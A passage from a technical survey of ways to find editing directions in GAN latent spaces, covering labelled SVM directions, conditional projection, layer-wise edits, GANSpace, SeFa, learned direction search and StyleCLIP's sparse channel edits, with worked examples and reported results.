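Every attribute pair that included pose or smile was within 0.10 of zero on both measures. Each SVM was trained on labels for only one attribute, so the agreement between the measures is good evidence that the linear model describes the Progressive GAN's latent space.

Karras and colleagues had already used flat boundaries to compare latent spaces. For each of CelebA's 40 attributes, they labelled 200,000 generated images, dropped the half with the least confident labels and fitted a linear SVM. They then computed the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about an image's label that remains once its side of the boundary is known. Their separability score is the exponential of the sum of these entropies over all 40 attributes, so a perfectly separable space scores 1 and less separable spaces score higher.

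StyleGAN's W space scored 3.79, better than the 10.78 of a traditional generator's Z space. This confirms the expectation that straight directions work better in W. The mapping network accounts for much of the improvement. W scored 6.81 with a one-layer network, 6.25 with two layers and 3.79 with eight. When Karras and colleagues added an eight-layer mapping network to the traditional generator, the mapped space scored 6.52, but the Z space's score worsened to 170.29.

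### Holding a second attribute still

When two normals are not perpendicular, an edit along one also moves the code along the other. In the Progressive GAN, making a woman look older tended to make her look male. Shen and colleagues correct this with conditional manipulation.

The aim is a direction u that raises attribute 1 without changing the score of attribute 2. A step of α along u changes that second score by λ₂α(n₂·u), so u must satisfy n₂·u = 0. The vector closest to n₁ that meets this condition is

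u = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

which removes the part of n₁ that lies along n₂. Since n₂ has length 1, n₂·u = n₁·n₂ − n₁·n₂ = 0.

Take a latent space with two dimensions, where the normal for age is n₁ = (1, 0) and the normal for gender is n₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so a step of 1 along n₁ moves the code 1 unit towards "old" and 0.6 units towards "male". The corrected direction is

u = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

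Adding u to the code moves it 0.64 units towards "old" and 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0 units towards "male". Ageing the face by a full unit requires multiplying u by 1/0.64, which gives (1, −0.75). This step has length 1.25, so the code moves 25% further than it would need to if gender could change.

The extra distance grows with the overlap between the normals. If their cosine is c, the code has to move 1/√(1 − c²) times as far. At the measured cosine of 0.49 for age and gender, that is only 15% further, but at 0.95 it is more than three times as far. If the normals coincide, u is zero and the edit can't be made this way.

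With several attributes to hold still, the method subtracts the projection of n₁ onto the whole plane that their normals span. Subtracting them one by one would overcorrect if they overlap. With the measured cosines, the direction for adding eyeglasses while holding age and gender is approximately

n_eyeglasses − 0.16 n_age − 0.44 n_gender

Using the separate cosines, 0.38 and 0.52, as coefficients would subtract too much and make the face younger. In Shen and colleagues' pictures, the jointly corrected direction added eyeglasses without the changes in age and gender that the uncorrected direction caused.

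### Orthogonal normals in W

The same projection separated eyeglasses from age in StyleGAN's Z space, but it has almost no effect in W. Nearly all the fitted normals there are already perpendicular, so n₁·n₂ is close to zero and there is little to subtract. However, moving along the age direction in W still adds eyeglasses to some faces. Shen and colleagues describe it as an age direction that includes eyeglasses but is orthogonal to the eyeglasses direction.

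Ageing a face can add eyeglasses even when the fitted normals for age and eyeglasses are orthogonal. The dot product of the normals measures whether the edit moves the code towards the fitted eyeglasses boundary, but the generator may draw eyeglasses according to a different, curved boundary. Suppose W had two dimensions, w₁ determined age, and eyeglasses appeared wherever w₂ + w₁² was greater than 1. If codes are spread symmetrically around w₁ = 0, the best flat boundary for eyeglasses has the normal (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the age normal, (1, 0). At the code (0, 0.5), the sum is 0.5, so the face has no eyeglasses. Ageing it by one unit gives (1, 0.5), where the sum is 1.5 and eyeglasses appear.

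Orthogonal directions need not be disentangled. In Z, the angle between the normal vectors of two boundaries determines the correlation between their scores, because the latent codes follow a normal distribution. W has no such fixed distribution, so attributes can change together even when their directions are orthogonal. Shen and colleagues suggest that a non-linear classifier might find better boundaries.

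### Balancing the labelled examples

The entanglement may come from the examples. In *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021) found that generated faces with eyeglasses were mostly old men, while those without were mostly young women. A direction that separates these two groups will also partly separate old from young.

The effect is easy to calculate for a simpler kind of direction, the difference between two groups' average codes. Suppose eyeglasses shift the average code by g and old age shifts it by h. If 80% of the people with eyeglasses are old but only 30% of the others are, the difference between the averages is g + (0.8 − 0.3)h = g + 0.5h. Adding eyeglasses with this direction therefore also adds half the shift for old age. If both groups have the same proportion of old people, the h terms cancel.

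Doubinsky and colleagues balance four attributes at once. They sort the labelled codes into the 16 possible combinations, draw about equally from each until they have 1,000 codes, and take the difference of averages. In the Progressive GAN, this method entangled attributes slightly less than projection did. In the W space of StyleGAN, it did about as well as the ordinary SVM in a 1,024-pixel version and helped considerably in a 256-pixel version.

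Balancing requires examples of every combination, and some are very rare. In *SC2GAN*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) generate the rare ones for StyleGAN2. They apply an entangled direction to only some layers of W+, which can produce, for example, an old face without eyeglasses. They then search for a single code in W that reproduces this image, add such codes to the original sample and fit the direction again. This approach is consistent with their explanation that age and eyeglasses are entangled in W because a straight path from young to old leads into a region where nearly everyone wears eyeglasses.

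Another remedy is to supply the correlated labels during fitting. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues, 2026) does this in a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes a face as a vector and uses a diffusion model to render the face from it. The method edits individual facial movements, many of which tend to occur together. To find the direction for one movement, it fits a linear model that takes both the vector and the labels of related movements as input, so the weights on the vector need not account for those related movements. For attributes without labels in the same dataset, such as eyeglasses, it uses projection.

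Kirchner and colleagues compared edited faces with real photographs of the same person making the intended movement, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Plain linear directions scored 0.8125. Supplying the related labels raised the score to 0.8233, and adding projection raised it to 0.8300. These gains are small, given standard errors of about 0.003. They also warn that projection can weaken the intended edit when attributes really overlap.

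### Applying a direction to some layers

Because StyleGAN's 18 layers can receive separate codes, Shen and colleagues could test where each direction takes effect. They applied each W direction to one group of layers at a time and measured the average rise in the classifier's score for the intended attribute:

| Layers edited | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
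| 0–1 (4×4) | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2–3 (8×8) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 4–5 (16×16) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6–7 (32×32) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8–17 (64×64 and up) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pose depends mostly on the two earliest layers and smiling on the next four. This roughly agrees with the channels Wu and colleagues found in StyleGAN2, where the smile channel was in a 16×16 layer and all four eyeglasses channels were in 8×8 layers. The last ten layers barely affect any of the five attributes. They mainly control texture and colour, for which Shen and colleagues had no classifier.

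Applying a direction only to the layers that most affect an attribute can remove side effects, but this works better for some attributes than others. Layers 2 and 3 alone produce almost all of the gender effect, but no group of layers does the same for age, whose effect is spread across layers 2 to 7. Chen and colleagues likewise found that editing only a few layers sometimes fails to produce the intended change for attributes that reshape the whole face.

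Labels can also show which layers hold information about an attribute, without any editing. In an example outside faces, *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) used a labelled dataset to measure how much information each of 16 layers' codes contains about an object's gloss, shape, colour and lighting.

### Linear models in recent work

Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, still use a single direction in StyleGAN2's W. They found latent codes for 1,336 photographs, half showing people under 18 and half showing people over 25. They then fitted a linear support vector regression, which predicts age in years instead of a yes-or-no label, and used its normalised weights as the age direction.

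The same step along this direction changed apparent age by different amounts depending on how old the person looked at the start, so λ in Shen and colleagues' equation was not constant. Luevano and colleagues used the same direction n for everyone but fitted a separate curve for each of nine age groups to convert steps into years.

They also measured how far they could age a face before face-recognition software stopped matching it to the original. When 75% of faces still had to match, one recognition model accepted children's faces edited to look as young as 2 or as old as 30, while another allowed a narrower range. Holding some of the 512 numbers in w fixed widened the range, which suggests that part of the fitted direction changed identity more than age. Luevano and colleagues used the linear method to make a public dataset of 20,000 artificial people, each at ten ages.

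Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, follow the SVM method more closely, using 5,000 generated face textures for simulated pedestrians. They move codes further if they lie far on the "absent" side of the boundary and less if they lie near or beyond it, because a fixed step can distort a face that already has the attribute. Labelled directions have also spread to text-to-image models. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) computes SVM normals and differences of averages from the vectors that represent a person's identity, and credits GAN editing for the idea.

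### What labels offer over channels

The main advantage of this approach is that the editor chooses the attribute in advance. Shen and colleagues write that their method can be extended to any other attribute for which a classifier exists. With a search for channels, by contrast, the generator may have no suitable one. Wu and colleagues found none for ten of 26 attributes.

The clearest case is age, which had no channel of its own but can be changed with one slider using a labelled direction. This works because a step in W usually changes nearly all the style channels together. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that channels chosen for their effect in one region of the face cannot control attributes that involve the whole image. Labelled directions also work in generators without style channels, such as the Progressive GAN.

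Learning a direction can take far fewer labelled examples than the 20,000 per attribute that Wu and colleagues give, which makes the need for labels less of a disadvantage. Doubinsky and colleagues fitted directions to 1,000 codes, though they generated and labelled at least 500,000 images to select those codes. Luevano and colleagues needed only 1,336 photographs with known ages. Even 1,000 and 1,336 are far more than the 10 to 30 examples Wu and colleagues used in their search for channels.

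However, even when a classifier's boundary predicts an attribute, moving the code in the corresponding direction may not produce it, and Shen and colleagues report that long steps can turn a face into a different person. It is also unclear how well flat boundaries work for images other than faces. Mitcheff, Khan and Czajka (2025), in *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Decoder-Based Generative Model's Latent Space*, note that nobody had yet demonstrated them for images of the iris. They compute a new path for each image instead of fitting one direction for all, using up to 30 small steps that adjust a property such as pupil size while penalising changes to the iris pattern that identifies the person.

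Shen and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that some attributes have no classifier, or no clear definition from which to build one. Their method cannot be used to search for a variation that nobody has thought to label.

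## The case for directions found without labels

A generator's weights and the distribution of its latent codes contain information about how its training pictures vary, including in ways nobody has labelled. Three methods from 2020 search this information for directions. Each method produces a list of directions, and a person then looks at what they do and names the useful ones.

Härkönen and colleagues favor this order because supervising every new control takes a lot of effort and it is hard to know in advance which edits a given GAN can make.

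### Principal components of the codes

Their method, GANSpace, applies principal component analysis (PCA) to StyleGAN's codes. PCA takes a cloud of points and finds the direction in which it is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. The first component is the unit vector v that maximises

vᵀCv

where C is the covariance matrix of the codes and vᵀCv is their variance along v.

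For StyleGAN, the procedure is to draw a million random codes z, pass them through the mapping network and run PCA on the resulting codes w. This takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer and gives 512 components. With the components as the columns of a matrix V, an edit is

w′ = w + Vx

where x holds one slider value per component. PCA on z itself would reveal nothing, because z varies equally in every direction. The mapping network stretches the cloud more in some directions than in others, and GANSpace relies on the stretched directions being meaningful.

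BigGAN has no mapping network, so Härkönen and colleagues run PCA on the output of its first linear layer and carry the components back to z. For each sampled code zⱼ, they compute its coordinate xⱼ along a component. They then find the latent direction u that best fits

u = argmin Σⱼ ‖u xⱼ − zⱼ‖²

The solution is u = Σⱼ xⱼzⱼ / Σⱼ xⱼ². Codes with large positive coordinates shift u towards them, and codes with large negative coordinates shift it away from them. The whole computation takes about an hour and a half.

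Many of the raw components mix several changes. In a StyleGAN2 trained on portraits, the second component turns the head and also changes apparent gender. When it is applied only to the first three layers, it still turns the head but affects gender much less. The fifth component changes age, hairstyle and lighting, but without the first five layers it changes mostly lighting. Some later components make specific changes when applied to a few layers, such as changing hair colour or the height of the hair above the forehead.

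BigGAN also allows edits by layer. Härkönen and colleagues changed the code for only some blocks and found controls for the lushness of foliage, the time of day and the amount of cloud. They judged these layer inputs more entangled than StyleGAN's because BigGAN was never trained with different codes for different layers.

People chose these examples by hand from a very large set. A generator with 18 layers has 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers, so 512 components allow more than 87,000 edits. The examples prove that good controls exist among these edits, but they are weak evidence of how common such controls are.

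### What the leading components carry

The order of the components is better evidence that PCA finds real structure. In every model that Härkönen and colleagues examined, only about the first 20 components produced large changes in layout and viewpoint. In the portrait model, the first 100 components account for 85% of the variance, and faces rebuilt from those alone keep nearly all their overall detail.

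To compare principal components with arbitrary directions, Härkönen and colleagues took a code for a StyleGAN2 cat and replaced some of its coordinates with random values:

| Directions | Fix these 8, randomise the other 504 | Randomise these 8, fix the other 504 |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 principal components | Pose and camera angle stay, appearance changes | Pose and camera angle change, appearance stays |
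| 8 random directions | Almost everything changes | Almost nothing changes |

As expected, the random directions have little effect, because eight perpendicular directions chosen at random hold on average 8/512 of the variance, or 1.6%. The first row is more informative. Large variance explains why the leading components change the picture a lot, but not why they change the pose without changing the cat's fur or colour.

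The evidence is sample images, with no numerical score. The separation is also less clean for some datasets. When the training photographs are aligned, so that every face sits in the same position, the leading components often change identity as well as pose.

The coordinates of w along different components are also nearly independent. Knowing one removes at most 0.3 of the 6.9 to 8.7 bits of uncertainty about another. This makes it reasonable to give each component its own slider, and Härkönen and colleagues report that edits along several components combine well.

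Searching without labels also revealed links between attributes that nobody had set out to look for. Making a car sportier tended to place it on an open road, while making it more family-oriented tended to place it in woods or on city streets. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Some edits had almost no effect on certain faces, such as adding wrinkles to a child or lipstick to a man. These results show what the generator learned from its training pictures, including biases that a search for pre-chosen attributes could easily miss.

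### The directions that move the styles most

*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) finds directions without sampling any codes. Its method, SeFa (short for "semantic factorization"), uses only the weights that first act on the latent code and takes less than a second per model.

In StyleGAN2, a step α along n changes the styles by αAn. If An is zero, the step leaves the image as it was. Shen and Zhou therefore look for the direction with the largest effect:

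maximise ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, subject to nᵀn = 1

Without the condition on length, doubling n would quadruple the score. The standard way to include such a condition is to subtract λ(nᵀn − 1) from the objective, where λ is an unknown number, and set the gradient to zero:

2AᵀAn − 2λn = 0, so AᵀAn = λn

Every solution n is an eigenvector of AᵀA, meaning a vector that the matrix only scales, so AᵀAn = λn. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ gives ‖An‖² = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. SeFa then takes the eigenvectors with the next largest eigenvalues as further directions. Using different eigenvectors is an added requirement, because repeating the top one would give a higher total score.

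The toy generator with two numbers in w and three style channels makes a short example:

A = [[2, 0], [0, 1], [1, 1]], so AᵀA = [[5, 1], [1, 2]]

The eigenvalues solve (5 − λ)(2 − λ) − 1 = 0, which gives λ = (7 ± √13)/2, or about 5.30 and 1.70. For the larger one, the first row of AᵀAn = λn reads 5n₁ + n₂ = 5.30n₁, so n₂ = 0.30n₁. Scaled to length 1, the direction is n ≈ (0.96, 0.29), and its effect on the styles is

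An ≈ (1.91, 0.29, 1.25)

The first eigenvector changes all three style channels, and so does the second, about (−0.29, 0.96). The step (1, −1) leaves the third channel unchanged but scores only 2.5 once scaled to length 1. SeFa doesn't select this step because the objective measures the total change in the styles, regardless of whether any channel stays unchanged.

The matrix SeFa uses depends on the generator. For a Progressive GAN, it is the matrix that transforms z into the first feature maps. For StyleGAN, the user picks a group of layers and stacks the matrices that produce their styles. For BigGAN, SeFa combines both kinds of weights.

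Shen and Zhou tested whether people could make sense of the results. For five StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 models, they took the top 50 eigenvectors from each of three groups of layers and applied them to 2,000 images. Ten people then judged how many of the 50 directions made an obvious change and how many had a recognisable meaning:

| Training images | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–5 | Layers 6 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
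| Anime faces | 12 / 12 | 26 / 26 | 38 / 50 |
| Cats | 14 / 15 | 21 / 28 | 47 / 50 |
| Cars | 10 / 10 | 16 / 22 | 22 / 34 |
| Churches | 15 / 15 | 18 / 26 | 48 / 50 |
| Street scenes | 9 / 9 | 12 / 18 | 15 / 36 |

The paper labels the first number in each pair as obvious changes and the second as meaningful ones. These labels may be swapped, since a change normally has to be visible before anyone can interpret it.

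On either reading, the first two layers have only about 9 to 15 directions that people noticed or understood, and later layers have more. In the car model, the early layers mostly control rotation, the middle ones shape and the late ones colour. The study supports the claim that SeFa finds many understandable directions, but it did not compare them with random directions or count how many of the 50 were near-copies of each other.

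Shen and Zhou also found directions in a Progressive GAN for hair colour, brightness and several hairstyles. These attributes lack the ready-made classifiers or yes-or-no labels that InterFaceGAN relies on.

### The eyeglasses that SeFa missed

SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses in the same Progressive GAN. Shen and Zhou moved 2,000 faces along each candidate direction and measured the change in an attribute classifier's scores. InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24. The direction they list for SeFa raised it by 0.09, while raising the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. These figures are identical to those for SeFa's gender direction, although Shen and Zhou write that eyeglasses share a direction with age.

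InterFaceGAN's result shows that a better direction existed in the latent space. Shen and Zhou say the failure occurred because eyeglasses are not a large variation and so do not satisfy SeFa's objective. The quantity ‖An‖² adds up the changes in all the features the first layer computes. An attribute that needs only a small change in those features gets a low score, even if later layers turn that change into something obvious.

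This limit on what SeFa ranks highly does not affect every generator. With StyleGAN, Shen and Zhou used a SeFa direction to remove eyeglasses from real photographs. The Progressive GAN rarely generated eyeglasses, which may have contributed to the failure there.

### Directions that another network can recognise

Variance and weight response are measured inside the generator, but Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, judge directions by the images they produce. Moving along a random direction usually changes several properties of the image at once, and different random directions affect overlapping properties. Voynov and Babenko therefore train a set of directions whose effects are easy to tell apart.

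The generator stays fixed while two other components learn together. One is a matrix M, whose K columns m₁ to m_K are the directions. The other is a network called the reconstructor, which receives an image pair

G(z) and G(z + εmₖ)

and has to work out which direction k produced the change and how large the shift ε was. With k̂ and ε̂ for its two answers, the loss is

min over M and the reconstructor of E[ L_cl(k, k̂) + λL_r(ε, ε̂) ]

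L_cl is the cross-entropy, which is large when the reconstructor gives the correct direction a low probability. L_r is the absolute error in the predicted shift, and the weight λ is 0.25. Each training pair uses a new random code, a random direction and a shift between −6 and 6. Shifts with a magnitude below 0.5 are enlarged to that magnitude, because they would barely alter the image.

Training adjusts both the directions and the reconstructor, so the columns of M shift towards changes that are easier to identify. In a GAN that generates handwritten digits, one column at first changed which digit appeared. After 100,000 training steps, it changed only the thickness of the strokes.

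The second term of the loss, L_r, rules out directions that turn every picture into the same fixed image. The reconstructor could easily identify such a direction, but it could not estimate the shift ε, because shifts of 3 and 5 would produce the same picture. Voynov and Babenko observed these "collapse" directions when they set λ to 0. In the digit model, people then found 27% of the directions interpretable, compared with 47% at λ = 0.25. The reconstructor identified 88% of the directions correctly in both cases, so a direction that is easy to identify is not necessarily meaningful. Setting λ to 2 also gave poor results, because most of the directions became similar, for instance all producing a zoom.

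A related shortcut is to make the columns of M very long. A huge shift outweighs z, so the picture is almost the same for every z. Voynov and Babenko prevent this by fixing every column's length at 1, and in some experiments they also require the columns to be perpendicular. Both versions found similar sets of directions.

The number of directions K has a large effect. For BigGAN, eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision looked at each direction applied to ten random codes. They accepted it if it worked consistently and changed a single, easily understood property:

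| K | Share accepted | Number accepted | Reconstructor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30% | 5 | 99% |
| 30 | 30% | 9 | 98% |
| 60 | 38% | 23 | 92% |
| 90 | 75% | 68 | 90% |
| 120 | 69% | 83 | 85% |

With only 15 directions, the reconstructor can tell them apart even if each one changes several properties, so nothing forces them to specialise. With more directions, the task gets harder, and changing several properties at once becomes a disadvantage. But the count of 83 overstates the variety, because Voynov and Babenko report that a high number of directions, K, often produces duplicates. For the digit model, the share of directions accepted stayed between 46% and 58% as K rose from 16 to 128, so the sharp improvement in BigGAN does not occur in every model.

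One BigGAN direction discovered without labels turns the background white and leaves the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to make training data for finding the main object in a photograph. They shifted each generated image along this direction and marked every pixel whose brightness stayed below 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, as part of the object. A segmentation network trained on these masks, with no hand-drawn outlines, reached a mean error of 0.099 on a standard set of real photographs, which was competitive with methods using the same amount of supervision. This is stronger evidence than a selection of attractive edits, because the masks had to be accurate enough to train another network.

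### What counts as a meaningful direction

GANSpace, SeFa and the learned search use different criteria to find meaningful directions. GANSpace looks for large variance among the codes, which puts rare attributes at a disadvantage. An attribute that shifts the code by a distance g and appears in a share p of the images adds p(1 − p)g² to the variance along that direction. An attribute in half of the images therefore adds 0.25g², while one in 2% of them adds about 0.02g², or roughly a thirteenth as much, even though both could look equally obvious in a picture.

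SeFa does not account for how much the codes vary along each direction. Suppose w₁ and w₂ in the toy generator are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. GANSpace picks (0, 1), the direction with the larger variance. SeFa still picks (0.96, 0.29), which lies mostly along w₁. Yet a step of one standard deviation changes the styles by 3√2 ≈ 4.2 along w₂ and by only √5 ≈ 2.2 along w₁. SeFa finds the direction in which a step of fixed length changes the styles most, which may not be the direction in which the generated pictures differ most.

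GANSpace and SeFa find the same directions in BigGAN's first layer. The layer computes y = Bz + b, where the entries of z are independent and have variance 1. GANSpace finds the principal components of y and uses regression to map them back to z, where they point along the eigenvectors of BᵀB. SeFa would compute the same vectors from the layer's weights. Zhang and Schomaker (2022) argue more generally in *OptGAN* that the two methods give almost identical results if GANSpace uses enough samples. That argument does not hold in StyleGAN's W space, because the mapping network makes the codes vary more in some directions than in others.

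Both methods return perpendicular directions, because C and AᵀA are symmetric matrices. But the directions for two attributes can overlap. In the Progressive GAN, for example, the labelled directions for age and gender were far from perpendicular, so no perpendicular set can contain both. Rotating either one to make them perpendicular would change its effect.

The learned search can avoid this restriction by requiring only that its columns have length 1. It can also find a small but easily visible change that SeFa may rank too low. However, a recognisable change can still combine several attributes. A direction that always adds a beard and turns the head is easy to identify, and the loss penalises it only if the combination makes it harder to distinguish from the other directions. The search may also miss subtle changes, since the reconstructor must be able to detect them.

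### Other criteria for the search

Zhang and Schomaker replace PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), which estimates components that are as statistically independent as possible. Principal components are uncorrelated, but they can still have a nonlinear relation. Zhang and Schomaker argue that attributes such as pose and smile should be independent, so they apply ICA to the first-layer weights of a text-to-image GAN, while still requiring the directions to be perpendicular. This argument is weaker for real faces, where attributes like age and eyeglasses occur together. ICA would probably also add little for StyleGAN2's w codes, because Härkönen and colleagues had already found that the codes' principal coordinates are nearly independent.

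*LatentCLR* (Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) also looks for recognisable directions, but without the reconstructor. It moves each code in a batch along every direction and records the change in the generator's internal features. A contrastive loss rewards changes that are similar when they come from the same direction and dissimilar when they come from different directions. The method can also train a small network that chooses the step based on the starting code. This non-linear version found three kinds of smile in a face generator.

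The directions that Yüksel and colleagues learned from BigGAN's pictures of one bird species, the bulbul, also worked on other classes. One that made the bird sit on a branch made a bulldog sit down or stand up. Yüksel and colleagues also asked 100 people whether the changes made by 32 directions were meaningful. The average participant said "yes" to about 14, "maybe" to 10 and "no" to 6. The paper's headline figure of about 80% counts the "maybe" answers as successes.

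*Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (Vali and Bäckström, 2024) addresses the limits of perpendicular directions by fitting a chain of straight segments to the codes in W. The chain starts with four points, and the method repeatedly doubles their number. Training moves the points so that the segments pass close to as many codes as possible. Each segment is a candidate direction, so a chain with 4,096 points gives 4,095 candidates, compared with 512 from PCA.

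Vali and Bäckström's method also makes naming directions easier. A user compares the images at neighbouring points to see what changes, instead of testing every direction on new images. In a 32-point chain for portraits, neighbouring points showed babies, hats and eyeglasses. Vali and Bäckström used segments of such chains as controls for adding hats and beards. A user still has to find the useful segments and choose which layers to edit.

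### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has applied these searches to other models and used them to speed up other kinds of editing. To explain a classifier of microscope images, *DiffEx* (2025) applies contrastive direction search to the latent space of an encoder that guides a diffusion model. It learns directions without labels, selects those that most affect the classifier's output, then shifts images along them to show which visible differences between cells matter.

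*DragGANSpace* (Odendaal, Kaushik and Halverson, 2025) combines PCA with DragGAN, a tool that lets a user drag a point in an image to a new position. DragGAN searches for a latent code that moves the point to its target, and PCA restricts the search to the leading components. Whether PCA shortened the search depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. When the edit covered three layers and the learning rate was 0.1, the search took 44 steps without PCA and 19 with 128 or 256 components. At a rate of 0.05, it took 17 steps without PCA and between 22 and 40 with it. At the lowest rate, none of the PCA searches finished within 150 steps.

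A single set of directions may not suit a whole latent space. In LatentGandr, Li and colleagues divide StyleGAN2's latent space into overlapping neighbourhoods and run PCA separately in each. For a generator of wild animals, six local components described the codes more accurately than eight global ones. This suggests that the distribution of codes is curved, so its main axes differ between regions.

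Better-fitting components did not make the controls easier to use. Li and colleagues asked 15 students to recreate six target images with both global sliders and local image grids. The students came about equally close to the targets with both, but needed more actions and time with the local grids. They also complained that some sliders changed several features together or duplicated each other, problems that also affect the other unsupervised methods.

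*PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, from the same lead researchers, that lets users define the direction themselves. A user browses a map of generated images and picks contrasting examples, such as cats with and without orange fur. The system subtracts one group's average code from the other's and applies the difference to any starting image. The user needs only examples that show the change, not a classifier or a name for it. The system works with StyleGAN2 and with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image diffusion model. Li and colleagues treat the resulting direction as an approximation that may hold in one part of the latent space and fail in another, so the interface lets users inspect the path and adjust the examples when an edit goes wrong.

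## The case for directions that use only a few channels

Single-channel edits and latent directions differ partly in how many channels they change. A single-channel edit has one nonzero entry in Δs, the change in StyleGAN2's styles, while a step in W usually produces thousands. An edit could also change five channels, or fifty. Such a sparse direction could control age, which no single channel does, while leaving most channels at their original values.

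Wu and colleagues end their paper by calling for meaningful directions that involve several style channels. These directions generally have to be built in S, because a step in W changes too many channels at once. They are hard to find because there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick even five of the 6,048 channels that scale feature maps, too many to inspect.

### From a text prompt to a direction

*StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) scores the channels with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, called its embedding, and the other does the same for a sentence. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and sentences close together.

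One of the paper's other methods, the latent mapper, trains a network for 10 to 12 hours per prompt to predict a separate step in W+ for each image. The predicted steps turned out to be similar from image to image, with average cosines between 0.73 and 0.84 for eight prompts. This suggested that one direction per prompt might be enough. The method for finding it, called global directions, has five steps:

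1. The user supplies a target, such as "a sports car", and a neutral description, such as "a car". The method puts each into a bank of sentence templates ("a cropped photo of the …") and averages the embeddings. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the text direction Δt.
2. For each style channel c, the generator makes 100 pairs of images. The two images in a pair differ only in channel c, which is five standard deviations above its original value in one and five below in the other. The difference between their embeddings is Δi_c.
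3. The relevance of the channel is the average dot product R_c = E[Δi_c · Δt]. It is large and positive if raising the channel changes the image in the way the text describes, and negative if lowering it does.
4. The method keeps the channels whose relevance reaches a threshold β: Δs_c = R_c if |R_c| ≥ β, and Δs_c = 0 otherwise.
5. The edited image is G(s + αΔs), where α sets the strength.

Step 3 assumes that a change in wording and the matching change in an image point in roughly the same direction in CLIP's embedding space. Step 2 doesn't involve the prompt, so it runs only once per generator and takes about four hours. After that, each edit takes 72 milliseconds.

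### What the threshold changes

Take an invented generator with five channels and the prompt "gray hair". With β = 0, the entries of Δs are simply the relevances:

| What the channel changes | β = 0 | β = 0.15 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayness of hair | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wrinkles | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Face shape | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Skin tone | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
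| Background | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted movement towards the text | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The last row is Σ R_cΔs_c, the distance the image's embedding should move along Δt if the channels' effects add up. Cutting the direction from five channels to two shortens that distance by only 10%, and the face shape, skin tone and background stay as they were. Cutting it to one channel shortens the distance by 28%. The editor can make up the difference by raising α by 40%, but this pushes the remaining channel further from its usual values.

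The threshold acts as a price per channel. Step 4 gives exactly the Δs that maximises

Σ R_cΔs_c − ½ Σ Δs_c² − ½β² × (number of nonzero entries)

because including channel c adds ½R_c² to the first two terms and costs ½β². A channel therefore earns its place only if its relevance is at least β.

Whether an edit should use only a few channels depends on the request. For the prompt "an old person", wrinkles and face shape would be part of the intended change, and a single-channel edit might produce a young face with grey hair. Patashnik and colleagues show the same trade-off in their pictures. With a high threshold, the prompt "grey hair" changed only the hair colour, while lower thresholds also added wrinkles and altered the face. They recommend lower thresholds for attributes like age. In their demonstrations, the initial threshold leaves 20 channels active for real faces, about 0.2% of the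 total, and 100 for cars and cats.

For gender, gray hair and lipstick, the edits looked very similar to Wu and colleagues' single-channel ones. A sparse direction therefore adds little for an attribute that already has its own channel, apart from the convenience of typing a prompt. It should help most with attributes that have no single channel. The method did less well with very specific or drastic changes. The prompt "Trump" produced his general features but not his identity, which the latent mapper captured better. The method turned tigers into lions easily but sometimes failed to turn them into wolves, which have a different shape.

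Research that uses classifiers instead of text also suggests that edits need few channels. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) ranks style channels by how strongly a classifier's output responds to them and finds that only a tiny fraction are associated with facial attributes.

### Channels that work together

Measuring channels one at a time can miss combinations. Suppose two channels have almost no visible effect separately but produce a new hairstyle together. Both would have a relevance near zero, so any useful threshold would discard them.

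*Learning Input-Agnostic Manipulation Directions in StyleGAN with Text Guidance* (Kim et al., 2023) argues that, in practice, testing channels one at a time misses effects that come from changing several together. GANSpace's 70th component gives a man a wide smile. StyleCLIP's global directions failed to reproduce that smile with prompts such as "smiling man" and "grinning man", even when both methods could change the same number of channels. The paper's own method, Multi2One, learns each channel's link to CLIP from directions that GANSpace and SeFa had already found. Those directions move many channels at once, so they contain information about these joint effects.

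Kocasarı, Dirik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleMC*, avoid scoring individual channels. They start with Δs = 0 and adjust all its entries together by gradient descent, minimising

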